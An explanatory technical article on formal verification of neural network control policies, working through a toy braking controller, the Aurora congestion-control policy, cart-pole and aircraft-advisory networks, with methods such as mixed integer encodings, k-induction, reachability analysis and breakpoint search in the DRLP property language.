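# Methods for answering questions about what neural network control policies do

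## What is a neural network control policy, and what can be asked about it?

A neural network control policy is a function, computed by a neural network, that turns what a machine senses into what it does next. A car might use one to set its brakes based on the measured distance to the car ahead. A computer might use one to set how fast it sends data based on measured internet delays. Engineers choose the structure of the network rather than writing the function line by line. A training procedure then adjusts the weights, the numbers that determine how inputs combine into outputs, until the machine performs well.

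Anyone who has a policy's weights can compute its output exactly for a single input, but nobody can tell from reading the weights whether the car ever fails to brake at close range. Researchers have therefore built methods that each answer one kind of question about a trained policy. The answers differ widely in how much they cover and how certain they are.

A policy maps states to actions. The state is what the controller observes at one moment, and the action is what it does in response. The full state of the world also includes things that no sensor reports, such as what the driver ahead is about to do, but in work on verifying policies, "state" usually means just the network's input. A deterministic policy always gives the same action in the same state, while a stochastic one gives each action a probability.

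### A braking policy small enough to check by hand

Take a car with two measurements: the gap g to the car ahead, between 0 and 8, and its own speed v, between 0 and 10. The units do not matter. The policy returns a brake level b:

b = ReLU(v − g) − ReLU(v − g − 4)

ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the most common building block of the networks that verification researchers study. It passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(x) = max(0, x).

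- With g = 6 and v = 4, b = ReLU(−2) − ReLU(−6) = 0 − 0 = 0. The gap is wide, the car is slow and the brakes stay off.
- With g = 3 and v = 5, b = ReLU(2) − ReLU(−2) = 2 − 0 = 2.
- With g = 1 and v = 9, b = ReLU(8) − ReLU(4) = 8 − 4 = 4.

The brake level b is thus v − g, clipped to the range 0 to 4. We say the policy "brakes" when b is at least 1, which happens exactly when the speed v exceeds the gap g by 1 or more.

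This policy is a small neural network with two inputs, one hidden layer of two ReLU units and one output. Both units weight the gap by −1 and the speed by 1, and the second also adds a constant, or bias, of −4. The output is the first unit minus the second. A reader can easily see that the first unit responds to danger and the second caps the response. Reading the units this way quickly stops working as networks grow. Each ReLU unit is either on or off for a given input, so a network with 48 of them has up to 2⁴⁸ on-off patterns, about 280 trillion, each with its own formula for the output.

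### Training by reward, and the case of Aurora

Most of the policies in this field come from reinforcement learning. At each time step the policy receives a state and returns an action; the environment then supplies a new state and a reward, a number that scores how things went. Training adjusts the weights to raise the expected return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

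R = E[Σₜ γᵗ rₜ]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of its value. The designer writes the reward but doesn't specify the correct action for each state, and the training procedure finds whatever behaviour scores well.

Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2019), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control*, used this procedure to build Aurora, a policy that sets how fast a computer sends data over the internet. Senders share links without knowing a link's capacity or what the other senders will do. Sending too slowly wastes capacity, while sending too fast makes packets of data wait in buffers along the way, and some never arrive. The established solutions are hand-written rules. One of them, TCP CUBIC, is the default in Linux and cuts the sending rate whenever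 a packet goes missing, even if congestion didn't cause the loss.

Aurora works in short time intervals with one sending rate for each. After every interval the sender computes three statistics from the receiver's acknowledgements:

- Latency inflation, which Jay and colleagues call the latency gradient, is the speed at which delay is rising or falling.
- The latency ratio is the current average delay divided by the smallest average so far on the connection, so 1 is the best possible value.
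- The send ratio is the number of packets sent divided by the number acknowledged. A value of 1 means that everything arrived, and 2 means that half of it did.

The network has 30 inputs, which are these statistics for ten intervals. Its output is a single number, a. If a is positive or zero, the sender multiplies its rate by 1 + 0.025a; if a is negative, the sender divides its rate by 1 − 0.025a. For example, an output of 4 raises the rate by 10%, and an output of −4 divides it by 1.1.

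The reward was 10 × throughput − 1000 × latency − 2000 × loss, with throughput in packets per second, latency in seconds and loss as a proportion of packets. An extra 100 packets per second therefore raises the reward as much as removing one second of latency or preventing the loss of half of all packets. Training with a discount factor of γ = 0 produced no useful policy, presumably because a full buffer lowers the reward only after the action that filled it.

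*Fair-Aurora* (2026), which studies how such controllers share a link, reports that Aurora used 93% of the capacity of a link whose capacity changed, nearly 30 percentage points more than CUBIC. Jay and colleagues trained Aurora in simulation on links of 1.2 to 6 megabits per second and found that it still worked at 128 megabits per second. It did badly on links with a delay of only 1 millisecond, where the noise from real packet processing, which the simulator left out, was about as large as the delay. The training scenarios were simple, with a single sender transmitting to a single receiver over a single link (*Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains*, 2024).

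Several research groups have since tried their methods on Aurora. Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that networks of this type are small enough for existing tools and that an engineer can interpret their inputs, unlike the pixels of a camera image. However, "Aurora" can refer to different networks. The original had two hidden layers, of 32 and 16 units, and used a smooth curve called tanh instead of ReLU. Amir and colleagues used a version with one hidden layer of 48 ReLU units. With ten intervals of history and a bias on every unit, both designs happen to have 1,537 adjustable numbers, but a result about one does not automatically apply to the other.

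### Why a good average score is not enough

To judge whether a policy is good, an engineer will first look at its average reward over many trial runs. This average weights each state by how often it occurred in those runs, so it barely reflects rare states and leaves out any that never occurred.

Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*, trained two policies for cart-pole, a standard exercise in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright. They trained the first in the ordinary way and the second with extra penalties for failing to push right when the cart is near the left end of its track and moving right, and the pole leans far to the right. Both policies scored 500 in all of 100 test episodes. Yet a verifier proved that the second policy always pushes right in those states and found that the first does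 not. The first policy had never broken this rule during training, so the failure didn't appear in the training log either. The failure does no harm if those states never arise, but they could arise if the cart started somewhere other than where it did in the tests or if someone bumped into it.

Copies of Aurora with similar average rewards can also follow different rules for handling a bad connection. Amir and colleagues trained several copies on the same data until their average reward was close to the original's, then searched for conditions in which a copy fails to slow down despite packet loss. Some copies failed only when the highest recent send ratio was at least twice the lowest. For others, the spread between the ratios did not matter. These copies always slowed down when all the ratios were below some value M, but could fail to when the ratios were allowed to go slightly above M.

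*Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues, 2026) measured how much policies differ when the same training procedure runs several times from different random starts. A modified procedure reduced that difference by up to a factor of 100 across 18 control tasks, without lowering performance. So most of the original variation in behaviour neither improved the score nor was limited by it.

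### Properties, verifiers and the closed loop

An engineer can ask about behaviour directly by stating a property. Yang and colleagues write a property of a network N as "for all x, P(x) ⇒ Q(N(x))", which means that for every state x that satisfies the condition P, the action N(x) satisfies the condition Q. For a given policy, the property is either true or false.

A first attempt at a property for the braking policy might be that it brakes whenever g ≤ 1. This is false, because the brake level is 0 when g = 1 and v = 0. But that car is standing still, so the fault is in the property, not the policy. A better version adds a condition on speed, so that the policy must brake whenever g ≤ 1 and v ≥ 2. This property is true because v − g is at least 2 − 1 = 1 in every state that P covers, so b is at least 1.

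A verifier is a program that does this kind of reasoning for networks too large to handle on paper. The user gives it the network, P and Q, and it looks for a state in which P holds and Q fails. There are two conclusive outcomes. If such a state exists, the verifier returns it as a counterexample, and the property is false; Yang and colleagues label this result "Falsified". If the verifier shows that no such state exists, the property is "Proven". Many papers use the words SAT and UNSAT instead, for "satisfiable" and "unsatisfiable", because the search is a search for values that satisfy a set of constraints. (On a hard query the program may also run out of time, which settles nothing.)

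The formulas in some of the original papers look reversed compared with those here, although the logic is the same. Amir and colleagues use Q for the behaviour they do not want, so a solution to "P and Q" is a violation. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) likewise defines its output set Y as the unsafe outputs.

Writing the property takes judgement. For example, we might want Aurora to slow down when many packets are going missing, even if delays stay low, as happens on links with small buffers. Yang and colleagues required a negative output whenever latency inflation is between −0.01 and 0.01, latency ratio is between 1 and 1.01, and send ratio is between 2 and 100, so "many packets" means at least half of them. The result, Falsified, applies to this version of the property, and a different threshold might have changed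 it.

All the properties so far are open-loop, meaning they concern the network alone. In use, a policy runs in a closed loop with its environment, where each action changes the next state, which determines the next action. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) makes the usual distinction between open-loop verification, which establishes how a network's outputs relate to its inputs, and closed-loop verification, which checks whether the whole sequence of states stays safe.

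We now know that the braking policy brakes whenever g ≤ 1 and v ≥ 2, but not that the car stops in time. At g = 1 and v = 2 the brake level is only 1, and whether that is enough depends on the road, the brakes and the car ahead, none of which appears in the formula. Marzari and colleagues point out that small errors can accumulate, so a policy that is robust at every step may still reach an unsafe state after many steps.

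For this reason, *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) argues that any safety argument has to cover the controller and environment together over time. A common method is to pass a set of states through the policy and the equations of motion, step after step, to compute all the states the system can reach, or a larger set that is certain to contain them. This takes a lot of computation. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes closed-loop methods that scale poorly to large networks or accept only certain kinds of unit, limits that open-loop verifiers don't have. All but one of the formal tools in Marzari and colleagues' comparison table analyse a single step.

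### Sorting the questions

Whether the loop is open or closed is one aspect of a question's scope, meaning how much of the policy's behaviour the question covers. The narrowest questions are about one decision, such as why b is 2 when g = 3 and v = 5. A property concerns a region of states. Other questions are about a run, such as one approach to a traffic jam, in which every action affects what happens next. Someone deciding whether to use a policy may want a description of the whole policy. Some researchers ask about the inside of the network, for instance what one hidden unit contributes to the action.

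Answers also differ in strength. A sound answer covers every case in the stated range. The one-line proof about g ≤ 1 and v ≥ 2 is sound and covers infinitely many states.

Sampling checks only the states that are tried, so it rules out common failures more reliably than rare ones. Suppose a tester draws 1,000 states at random from a region and the policy brakes in all of them. If the policy failed to brake in 1% of the region, the chance of this result would be about 1 in 23,000, so the tester can rule out a failure rate that high. If it failed in 0.01% of the region, the same result would occur nine times out of ten. For this reason, Marzari and colleagues hold that testing alone cannot rule out failures under rare conditions.

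A fitted answer comes from a simpler model adjusted to imitate the policy. The simpler model is easy to read, but the answer describes that model and may not hold for the policy. For the braking policy, the best imitation that uses only a threshold on speed is "brake when v is at least 5". It agrees with the policy on 80% of the state space, but at g = 0.5 and v = 4.5 it leaves the brakes off, while the policy applies them at the maximum level of 4.

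The table lists the main questions with the usual methods for each.

| Question | Scope | Usual method | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the policy ever do this? | Region of states, or runs | A verifier checks a property | Sound |
| At what value does the answer change? | Region of states | Repeated checks of a property with one number left open, to find the breakpoint where the verdict switches | Sound at each value checked |
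| Which inputs does a decision depend on? | One decision | A set of inputs that forces the action by itself; or an importance score for each input | Sound for forcing sets; sampled or fitted for most scores |
| What would have made the policy act differently? | One decision or one run | Search for a nearby state, or another sequence of actions, with a different result | Sound if a verifier excludes anything nearer; otherwise sampled |
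| When does the policy do this, and what does it do then? | Whole policy | Descriptions in words or rules, built from recorded behaviour | Sampled |
| Can a simpler model stand in for the network? | Whole policy | A decision tree or short program trained to imitate the policy | Fitted |
| In what situations does a behaviour appear? | Whole policy | Grouping of similar states; selection of revealing runs | Sampled |
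| What happens inside the network? | Hidden units | Recording the units' activity, or changing it | Mostly sampled |

The same question can be answered by different methods. Yang and colleagues used a verifier to answer five questions about Aurora: where its decisions change, whether they change in the direction common sense suggests, what the nearest input with a different outcome is, how strongly the output reacts to a small disturbance, and which input matters most. Other researchers usually answer the last question by sampling. All of these answers need care, partly because even a sound method can lead to an unsound conclusion if the property it checks leaves out the case that matters.

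*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and classifies them by what a method explains and how. A method can explain the policy as a whole, a sequence of interactions or a single action. The survey counts 176 works on policies, 90 on actions and only 13 on sequences, with some works in more than one group. Saulières attributes the imbalance to the influence of research on classifiers. Classifiers sort one input at a time, with no sequence of interactions to explain, and methods for them usually explain either a single output or the entire model.

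The "how" is the form an explanation takes. A policy can be made readable through a decision tree, a summary of typical behaviour, a clearer description of its environment or a visual display. A single action can be explained by the inputs that mattered or by the results to expect from it. The scheme doesn't distinguish methods by the strength of their answers, so one that proves something and one that estimates it can fall into the same category. It also has no separate category for questions about a region of states. Model checking, which verifies whether a system satisfies a stated property, appears under "related domains" with three examples and a recommendation that researchers who explain policies use it more.

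## Can a yes-or-no question about a policy be settled for certain?

A yes-or-no question about a policy built from ReLU units can in principle be settled for certain. Such a network is a finite set of linear formulas, one for each on-off pattern of its units, and a program can check them all. In practice, this can take too long, especially when the question concerns a whole run rather than a single decision.

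### Turning a network into constraints

A verifier searches for a counterexample, so it needs the network and the property as constraints on the same variables. The weighted sums in a network are linear equations already. A ReLU unit is not linear, but it has only two linear pieces. Lomuscio and Maganti (2017), in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, choose between the pieces with a switch δ that must be 0 or 1. If u is the weighted sum that enters the unit and x is the unit's output, the constraints are:

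x ≥ u, x ≥ 0, x ≤ u + Mδ, x ≤ M(1 − δ)

M is a constant at least as large as the largest absolute value u can reach. When δ = 0, the first and third constraints force x = u, so the unit is on. When δ = 1, the second and fourth force x = 0, and the first then requires u ≤ 0, so the unit is off. A problem of this form is called a mixed integer linear program, and fast general-purpose solvers for it existed long before anyone applied them to neural networks. Lomuscio and Maganti show that the program has a solution exactly when some permitted input produces the output in question.

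M must be large enough that the constraints allow every possible state. In the braking policy, the sum that enters the second unit can fall to −12, so M = 12 is large enough. With M = 5, the constraints would exclude, without warning, every state in which v − g is above 5, and the solver could "prove" a property that fails in those states.

Take the property that the policy brakes whenever g ≤ 1 and v ≥ 2. The solver adds g ≤ 1, v ≥ 2 and b < 1 to the constraints and looks for a solution. The two units have four on-off patterns:

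- If both units are off, v − g is at most 0, but in these states it is at least 1.
- If only the first is on, b equals v − g, which is at least 1.
- If both are on, b is 4.
- If only the second is on, v − g must be at most 0 and at least 4, which is impossible.

No pattern allows b < 1, so the property is proven. Without the condition v ≥ 2, the pattern with both units off has the solution g = 1, v = 0, which is the counterexample where the car stands still.

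Good solvers avoid listing the patterns by bounding the network's output. In the states that the property covers, v − g lies between 1 and 10, so the first unit is always on. The sum entering the second unit, u = v − g − 4, lies between −3 and 6. On that range the ReLU never rises above the straight line from 0 at u = −3 to 6 at u = 6, so the second unit's output is at most ⅔(u + 3). The brake level is therefore at least u + 4 − ⅔(u + 3) = u/3 + 2, which is never below 1. This proves the property without checking each pattern. When such a bound is too loose to settle the question, the solver uses a procedure called branch and bound, which picks one undecided unit, treats "on" and "off" as separate cases and computes tighter bounds for each.

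### Why the search can take so long

Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Its own solutions are easy to check because, given the on-off pattern, only a linear program remains to be solved.

To see why the finding is hard, consider 3-SAT, the standard problem of this kind. It asks for a choice of true or false for each variable that makes every clause in a list true, where a clause looks like "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". A network with one hidden layer can represent this. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, with 1 for true, and the output adds up the following terms:

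- Each variable contributes x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero only if x is exactly 0 or exactly 1.
- Each clause contributes one ReLU that is zero if the clause is true. For the clause above, this is ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃).

No term can be negative, so the output is zero only for inputs that solve the 3-SAT problem. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output stays positive could therefore quickly solve 3-SAT and every other problem in the class. Nobody knows a method whose running time always grows only polynomially with the size of the network.

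This describes the worst case, and actual queries vary a great deal in how long they take. Lomuscio and Maganti tested several questions about one network with 232 hidden units, trained to swing up a two-jointed arm. Answering them took from under half a second to 47 seconds.

### A fault in a cart-pole controller

Lomuscio and Maganti also trained a controller for cart-pole, with three hidden layers of 16 units. Its two outputs estimate the future reward from pushing the cart to the left and to the right, and the controller picks the push with the higher estimate. They asked whether the estimate for "right" ever fails to beat the estimate for "left" by a set margin in four situations where right is the correct choice:

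- The cart stands still in the middle of the track and the pole leans 5 degrees to the right (margin 100).
- The cart is within 0.5 of the middle and almost still, and the pole leans 4 to 5 degrees to the right (margin 100).
- The cart is at least 2 to the left of the middle, on a track that ends at 2.4, with a speed of at most 0.2 either way. The pole leans 1.5 to 2 degrees to the right (margin 10).
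- The cart is again at least 2 to the left, but its speed can reach 0.4, and the pole can be anywhere from 2 degrees right to 1 degree left, turning slowly to the left (margin 10).

The solver found no counterexample in the first three situations. The first is a single state, but the next two cover infinitely many states. In the fourth situation, the solver returned a state in which the cart is at −2.0 and moving left at 0.4, while the pole leans 0.15 degrees to the right. A push to the right would help correct both the cart's position and the pole's lean, but the controller pushes left. The search took less than a second.

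Computers round numbers, which could make a real counterexample look impossible. Lomuscio and Maganti therefore let the values passed between layers deviate slightly and had the solver minimize the total deviation, with a limit of one millionth for networks like this one.

All four answers are open-loop, so they don't tell us whether the pole falls.

### From one decision to a whole run

The braking policy shows how far a correct decision can be from a safe run. Suppose the car ahead stands still, and in each time step the speed and the gap change as follows:

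v′ = v − b, g′ = g − v′/4

At v = 10 and g = 1, the policy brakes fully, with b = 4, as the property requires. The new speed is 6 and the new gap is 1 − 6/4 = −0.5, so the car crashes even though the policy took the best action available, because it was too late to avoid the crash.

To ask about runs, an engineer can unroll the network. This means making k copies of it and adding constraints for the environment, so that the output of each copy affects the input of the next. Write I(x) for "a run can start in state x", T(x, x′) for "the policy and environment can lead from x to x′ in one step", and Good(x) for "nothing is wrong in state x". Bounded model checking asks whether the following holds for all states x₀ to xₖ₋₁:

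I(x₀) ∧ T(x₀, x₁) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₂, xₖ₋₁) ⇒ Good(x₀) ∧ … ∧ Good(xₖ₋₁)

The symbol ∧ means "and". If the statement is false, the solver returns a complete run that ends in failure. If it's true, there is no failure in the first k states, but there could be one later. For example, if every run of the braking car starts with g = 8, bounded model checking will never find a crash, but no value of k is large enough to prove that there is none.

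A proof for all time needs an invariant, a set of states that the system never leaves once it is inside. For the braking car, one invariant is the set of states in which g is positive and v − g is at most 4. In these states the brake level is v − g, or 0 if v − g is negative, so the new speed v′ is at most g. The gap shrinks by v′/4, which is at most a quarter of g, so it stays positive. The new difference v′ − g′ equals (v′ − g) + v′/4, which is at most g/4, and so at most 2 because g never exceeds 8. The new state is therefore also in the set, so a car that starts in the set never crashes. This covers every run that starts with g = 8, since v is at most 10.

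An invariant doesn't need to contain every safe state. At v = 10 and g = 5 the car is outside the set but still safe, because one step later it is at v = 6 and g = 3.5, which is inside. Finding a useful invariant is hard, and Amir and colleagues note that no algorithm can do it for every system.

Sometimes k-induction avoids the need to find one. It asks whether k good states in a row, starting anywhere, always lead to another good state:

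Good(x₀) ∧ … ∧ Good(xₖ₋₁) ∧ T(x₀, x₁) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ⇒ Good(xₖ)

If this holds, and bounded model checking has shown that the first k states of every run are good, then all later states are good too. Yang and colleagues give both formulas with extra terms for the limits of the state space and for conditions specific to one property.

A state is "good" here if the braking car's gap is positive. With k = 1 the proof fails because the good state v = 10, g = 1 leads to a crash. With k = 2 it fails because the car can go from v = 10, g = 1.75 to v = 6, g = 0.25 and then to v = 2, g = −0.25. With k = 3 it succeeds. While v − g is above 4, the policy reduces the speed by 4 at each step, so after two steps the speed is at most 2 and v − g can no longer be above 4. The car is therefore always inside the invariant by the third good state, and the solver does not need to be given the invariant to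 prove this.

A failed k-induction query leaves the question open, because its counterexample may start in a state that no real run reaches. Amir and colleagues' tool therefore looks for a real violation with bounded model checking, then tries a proof by k-induction. If neither works, it raises k by one and tries again.

### Four questions about Aurora

This tool is the second version of whiRL. *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) introduced the first version, which used only bounded model checking, for policies that run computer networks. The whiRL researchers checked Aurora against four properties. Conditions are "excellent" when delay is steady and near the minimum and no packets are lost. "Heavy loss" means that delay stays just as low but at least half of all packets are lost.

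| Conditions | Required behaviour | whiRL's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Aurora doesn't keep the same rate forever | Proven |
| Excellent | Aurora eventually raises its rate | Proven |
| Heavy loss | Aurora lowers its rate at once | Falsified |
| Heavy loss | Aurora eventually lowers its rate | Proven |

Yang and colleagues later showed that both properties containing "eventually" were false, and whiRL's developers confirmed that their own verdict on heavy loss was a mistake.

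The property that Aurora lowers its rate at once is a safety property, which requires that something bad never happens, so a single bad state violates it. The others are liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. No single state can violate a liveness property, since the good event might still come. For liveness, k-induction therefore uses the solver to check whether k consecutive states can all lack the good event. If it proves they cannot, the event must occur at least once in any k steps. A run can violate a liveness property by returning to an earlier state without the good event occurring in between, because it can then repeat the loop forever. For Aurora, the loop can be a single state, because if all ten intervals in its history have identical statistics, the next interval can leave the history unchanged.

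After each step, Aurora's history drops its oldest interval and gains a new one. The constraints enforce this shift but don't model a link, so the new statistics can take any values within the stated ranges. A proof therefore covers any link whose measurements stay in those ranges, but a counterexample might need a link that behaves very oddly. The overlap between histories also makes the problem smaller, because five consecutive histories contain only 42 different numbers, while five separate copies of Aurora would have 150 inputs.

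The solving time rises steeply with k. Amir and colleagues needed a few seconds for the query on raising the rate, with k = 2, and about four and a half hours for the query on eventually lowering it, with k = 5. The second query involved only 240 hidden units, 48 in each of five copies of the network.

A more general question is sometimes easier to settle. DeepRM is a policy that assigns waiting jobs to a computer cluster, and whiRL had found cases where DeepRM tried to schedule a job although no resources were free. Amir and colleagues then extended the question to every possible level of resource use. In a few seconds they proved that, whenever the queue holds five identical jobs, DeepRM ranks scheduling job 2 above waiting, however full the cluster is. The earlier counterexamples were instances of this rule.

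### Following sets of states

Reachability analysis passes a whole set of states through the policy and the equations of motion. It usually works with simple shapes that enclose the exact sets. If no shape touches the unsafe states, the system is safe for the number of steps analyzed.

The simplest shape is a box, with one range for each variable. Let the braking car start with v between 4 and 6 and g between 3 and 4. Then v − g lies between 0 and 3, and so does b. Calculating with the ranges alone gives a new speed between 1 and 6 and a new gap between 1.5 and 3.75. After a second step the lowest gap in the box is 0, so the analysis can't exclude a crash, although the real gap is never below 1.68. This false alarm occurs because the box doesn't record that the fastest cars also brake hardest, so it isn't evidence against the policy. Finer shapes keep more of these connections but take more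 computation.

Predicate abstraction groups states by yes-or-no statements about them, called predicates. It draws an arrow from one group to another if the policy can lead from at least one state in the first to at least one in the second. If no path of arrows leads from the starting groups to an unsafe group, the policy is safe for runs of any length. For the braking car, the predicates "g > 0" and "v − g ≤ 4" are enough to prove safety, because the group in which both are true has an arrow only to itself. With "g > 0" as the only predicate, an arrow leads from the group in which it is true to the crashes, so the method cannot prove the policy safe.

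Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2022), in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, tried this on policies for puzzles and simple transport tasks. The networks had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 units, and the researchers supplied the predicates by hand. In a block-stacking task with random failures, they proved the policy safe from every group of starting states. In a sliding-tile puzzle, they did so for 4,839 of 4,900 groups. In a racing game, they proved nothing until there were enough predicates to put every state in its own group.

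For comparison, they ran bounded model checking on the same tasks with a 12-hour limit. With the smallest network, it found a three-step crash in the racing game in 37 seconds. But it never got beyond 12 steps in that game, or beyond 7 in the other tasks. These results are typical of the method, which is good at finding short failures but of little use for showing that there are none.

### Guarantees without a time limit

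Most closed-loop tools give guarantees that cover seconds of operation, but a cruise control has to be safe however long the trip is. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, get unlimited guarantees by separating the physics from the network. Their method has four steps:

1. Engineers write down a control envelope, a rule that states which actions are acceptable in each state and leaves the choice among them open. The envelope for cruise control always permits full braking, and permits other accelerations if the distance and speeds meet certain conditions.
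2. They prove in a logic for physical motion that any controller that follows the envelope stays safe forever. The proof uses an invariant and doesn't mention the network.
3. A program turns the envelope into a formula that relates states to permitted actions.
4. A verifier checks that the network's action satisfies this formula in every state of the invariant.

The last step is an ordinary open-loop question. If the verifier's result is yes, a theorem by Teuber and colleagues extends the unlimited-time guarantee to the network.

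The braking car shows why this works. The earlier proof used only one fact about the policy, that the new speed is at most g, which means b is at least v − g. So the same proof covers any network that brakes at least this hard throughout the invariant, as long as it doesn't put the car into reverse. The verifier only has to check one decision, with no unrolling.

Real envelopes are harder to check because they contain curves. Stopping distance, for instance, grows with the square of speed, but standard verifiers accept only linear constraints. Teuber and colleagues enclose each curve between straight lines, pass the resulting pieces to a standard verifier, and test every counterexample against the exact formula. Without that test, false counterexamples would have made one of their proofs fail.

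The method was applied to eight networks that advise pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes close. Each network has six hidden layers of 45 units, and the previous advice determines which network is used. The analysis considered intruders in level flight and left out the output "clear of conflict". Two of the networks were proved safe, in about 20 minutes each. The other six were unsafe, and mapping all their unsafe regions took between 3.7 and 5.5 hours per network. In one case, a network tells a pilot to descend after earlier advice to climb, and six seconds later the aircraft are dangerously close.

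The guarantee requires correct equations of motion and an envelope that someone has already proved safe. Such envelopes exist for well-studied problems like collision avoidance. Where none exists, engineers must first solve the control problem, at least well enough to say which actions are acceptable.

### What size of network and system is within reach?

Verifiers can handle fairly large policies when the question concerns a single decision. Pensieve, which picks one of six quality levels for the next piece of a streamed video, has about 110,000 adjustable numbers. Dethise, Canini and Narodytska (2021), in *Analyzing Learning-Based Networked Systems with Formal Verification*, checked various properties of it within seconds. Other researchers had noticed that Pensieve rarely chose one of the levels, and Dethise and colleagues proved that no input makes that level the most likely choice. They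 kept the search small by excluding impossible inputs, such as a buffer holding more video than it has room for.

Whether a question can be settled for certain depends as much on the size of the input region as on the size of the network. Teuber and colleagues point out that some tools handle networks with hundreds of thousands of ReLU units, but only for tiny regions around individual inputs. Their own proofs cover the full range of inputs, for networks of up to 270 units. They considered this to be at the frontier for such questions in 2024.

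Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, also work with broad ranges. They ask how a policy π responds to a change s in its input, wherever it starts:

for all x and all permitted s, f(π(x), π(x + s)) ≤ d

The function f measures the change in the action and d is the largest change allowed. With a suitable f, the formula can express the requirement that more packet loss never makes Aurora send faster, without anyone choosing particular states to test. The solver needs two copies of the network, so the problem is about twice as large. Zangooei and colleagues split this problem into smaller questions that each compare particular outputs of the two copies. This made the analysis practical for Aurora, Pensieve and a policy that allocates wireless capacity, although they report limits. They ran several kinds of solver because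 each had different strengths.

Questions about whole runs remain much harder. In the examples above, unrolling covered a handful of steps for networks with tens or hundreds of units. Proofs that cover runs of any length need an invariant, an envelope or well-chosen predicates, which people usually have to supply.

The policies that now control general-purpose robots are far larger than any of these networks. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, observe that the complexity that made learned robot policies useful also seems to limit how confident anyone can be in them. An engineer who can't prove that a property holds can still try falsification, which means searching for a run that breaks the property. Finding such a run settles the question, but a failed search doesn't prove that none exists.

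## At what value does the answer change?

Aurora can fail to slow down when at least half of all packets are lost, but someone had to choose that threshold. The property might hold if it covered only losses above 60%, or above 90%. Each verifier call settles the question for one threshold, so finding where the answer changes takes a series of calls with different thresholds.

*Reinfier and Reintrainer* (Yang, Zheng and Chen, 2024), the study behind several of the Aurora checks described earlier, introduces a tool called Reinfier that automates this series. The user writes the property as a template with a number left open, and Reinfier searches for breakpoints, the values of that number at which the verdict switches between Proven and Falsified.

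### Templates and property spaces

Take this template for the braking policy, with a left open:

g in [0, 2] and v in [a, 10] ⇒ b is at least 2

The property is hardest to satisfy when the gap is widest and the speed is lowest, at g = 2 and v = a. In that state, v − g = a − 2, so the brake level reaches 2 only if a is at least 4. The property is false for a below 4 and true for a of 4 or more, so the only breakpoint is a = 4.

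A template's property space is the set of all properties it can produce. Here it has one dimension, the value of a, which ranges from 0 to 10. It is distinct from the state space, which has two dimensions, gap and speed. Each point in the property space, such as a = 4, represents one property, which covers a rectangle of states.

Leaving part of a property open is an older idea. *Mining Parametric Temporal Logic Properties in Model Based Design for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2015) traces it to William Chan, who put placeholders into formulas about events over time and had an algorithm search for ways to fill them that make the formula true. Reinfier's immediate forerunner is UINT, which Huang and colleagues published in 2023. Yang and colleagues credit UINT as the first method to pose several questions about a policy's reasons as problems for the solvers that verifiers use. But UINT needs a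 different method for each question and handles only robustness, the requirement that small changes in the input leave the action nearly the same. Reinfier also handles safety and liveness properties, and it uses the same method, a search for breakpoints, for all its questions.

### Writing a template in DRLP

Reinfier reads properties in a small language called DRLP (Deep Reinforcement Learning Property), which borrows its syntax from Python. For three values of a, the braking template would look like this:

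```
_a = [3, 4, 5]
@Pre
[0, a] <= x[0] <= [2, 10]
@Exp
y[0] >= [2]
```

The lines before `@Pre` assign values to variables. The lines between `@Pre` and `@Exp` give the condition on the state, and the lines after `@Exp` give the condition on the action. `x[0]` is the first state, with gap and speed in that order, and `y[0]` is the brake level in that state. The underscore in `_a` makes the program produce one property for each value in the list. If two variables have lists, it produces one for each combination. Without the first line, `a` has no value and the script is a template.

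DRLP can also describe several time steps. Safety properties use loops marked `range`, which join their conditions with "and". Liveness properties use loops marked `orange`, which join them with "or", because a liveness property needs only one good action.

Yang and colleagues designed DRLP because they found existing ways of encoding properties hard to use. They attribute whiRL's wrong result on Aurora to an encoding error, which they take as a sign of how much readable syntax matters. Reinfier translates the DRLP script and the network for existing verifiers, which do the proving, and it can compare results from more than one verifier.

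### Linear, binary and iterative search

Linear search checks the values in order. For the braking template with steps of 0.1, it makes 101 verifier calls and finds that the verdict changes between 3.9 and 4.

Binary search needs far fewer calls:

1. Check both ends of the range. Here a = 0 is Falsified and a = 10 is Proven. If the two verdicts were the same, the search would stop.
2. Check the midpoint, a = 5. The verdict is Proven, as at the upper end, so the upper end moves down to 5.
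3. Check the new midpoint, a = 2.5. The verdict is Falsified, so the lower end moves up to 2.5.
4. Continue until the two ends are less than 0.1 apart.

This takes nine calls, two for the ends and seven for midpoints, and places the breakpoint between 3.98 and 4.06.

Reinfier can shorten the search further with counterexamples. Suppose that at a = 2.5 the verifier returns the state g = 2, v = 3.8, in which the brake level is only 1.8. Every property with a up to 3.8 also covers this state and is therefore false, so the lower end of the search can move straight to 3.8.

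Iterative search suits a parameter with no obvious upper limit. It multiplies the value by a fixed factor until the verdict changes, then switches to one of the other methods. If it started at a = 1 and doubled the value each time, it would find that 1 and 2 fail and 4 succeeds.

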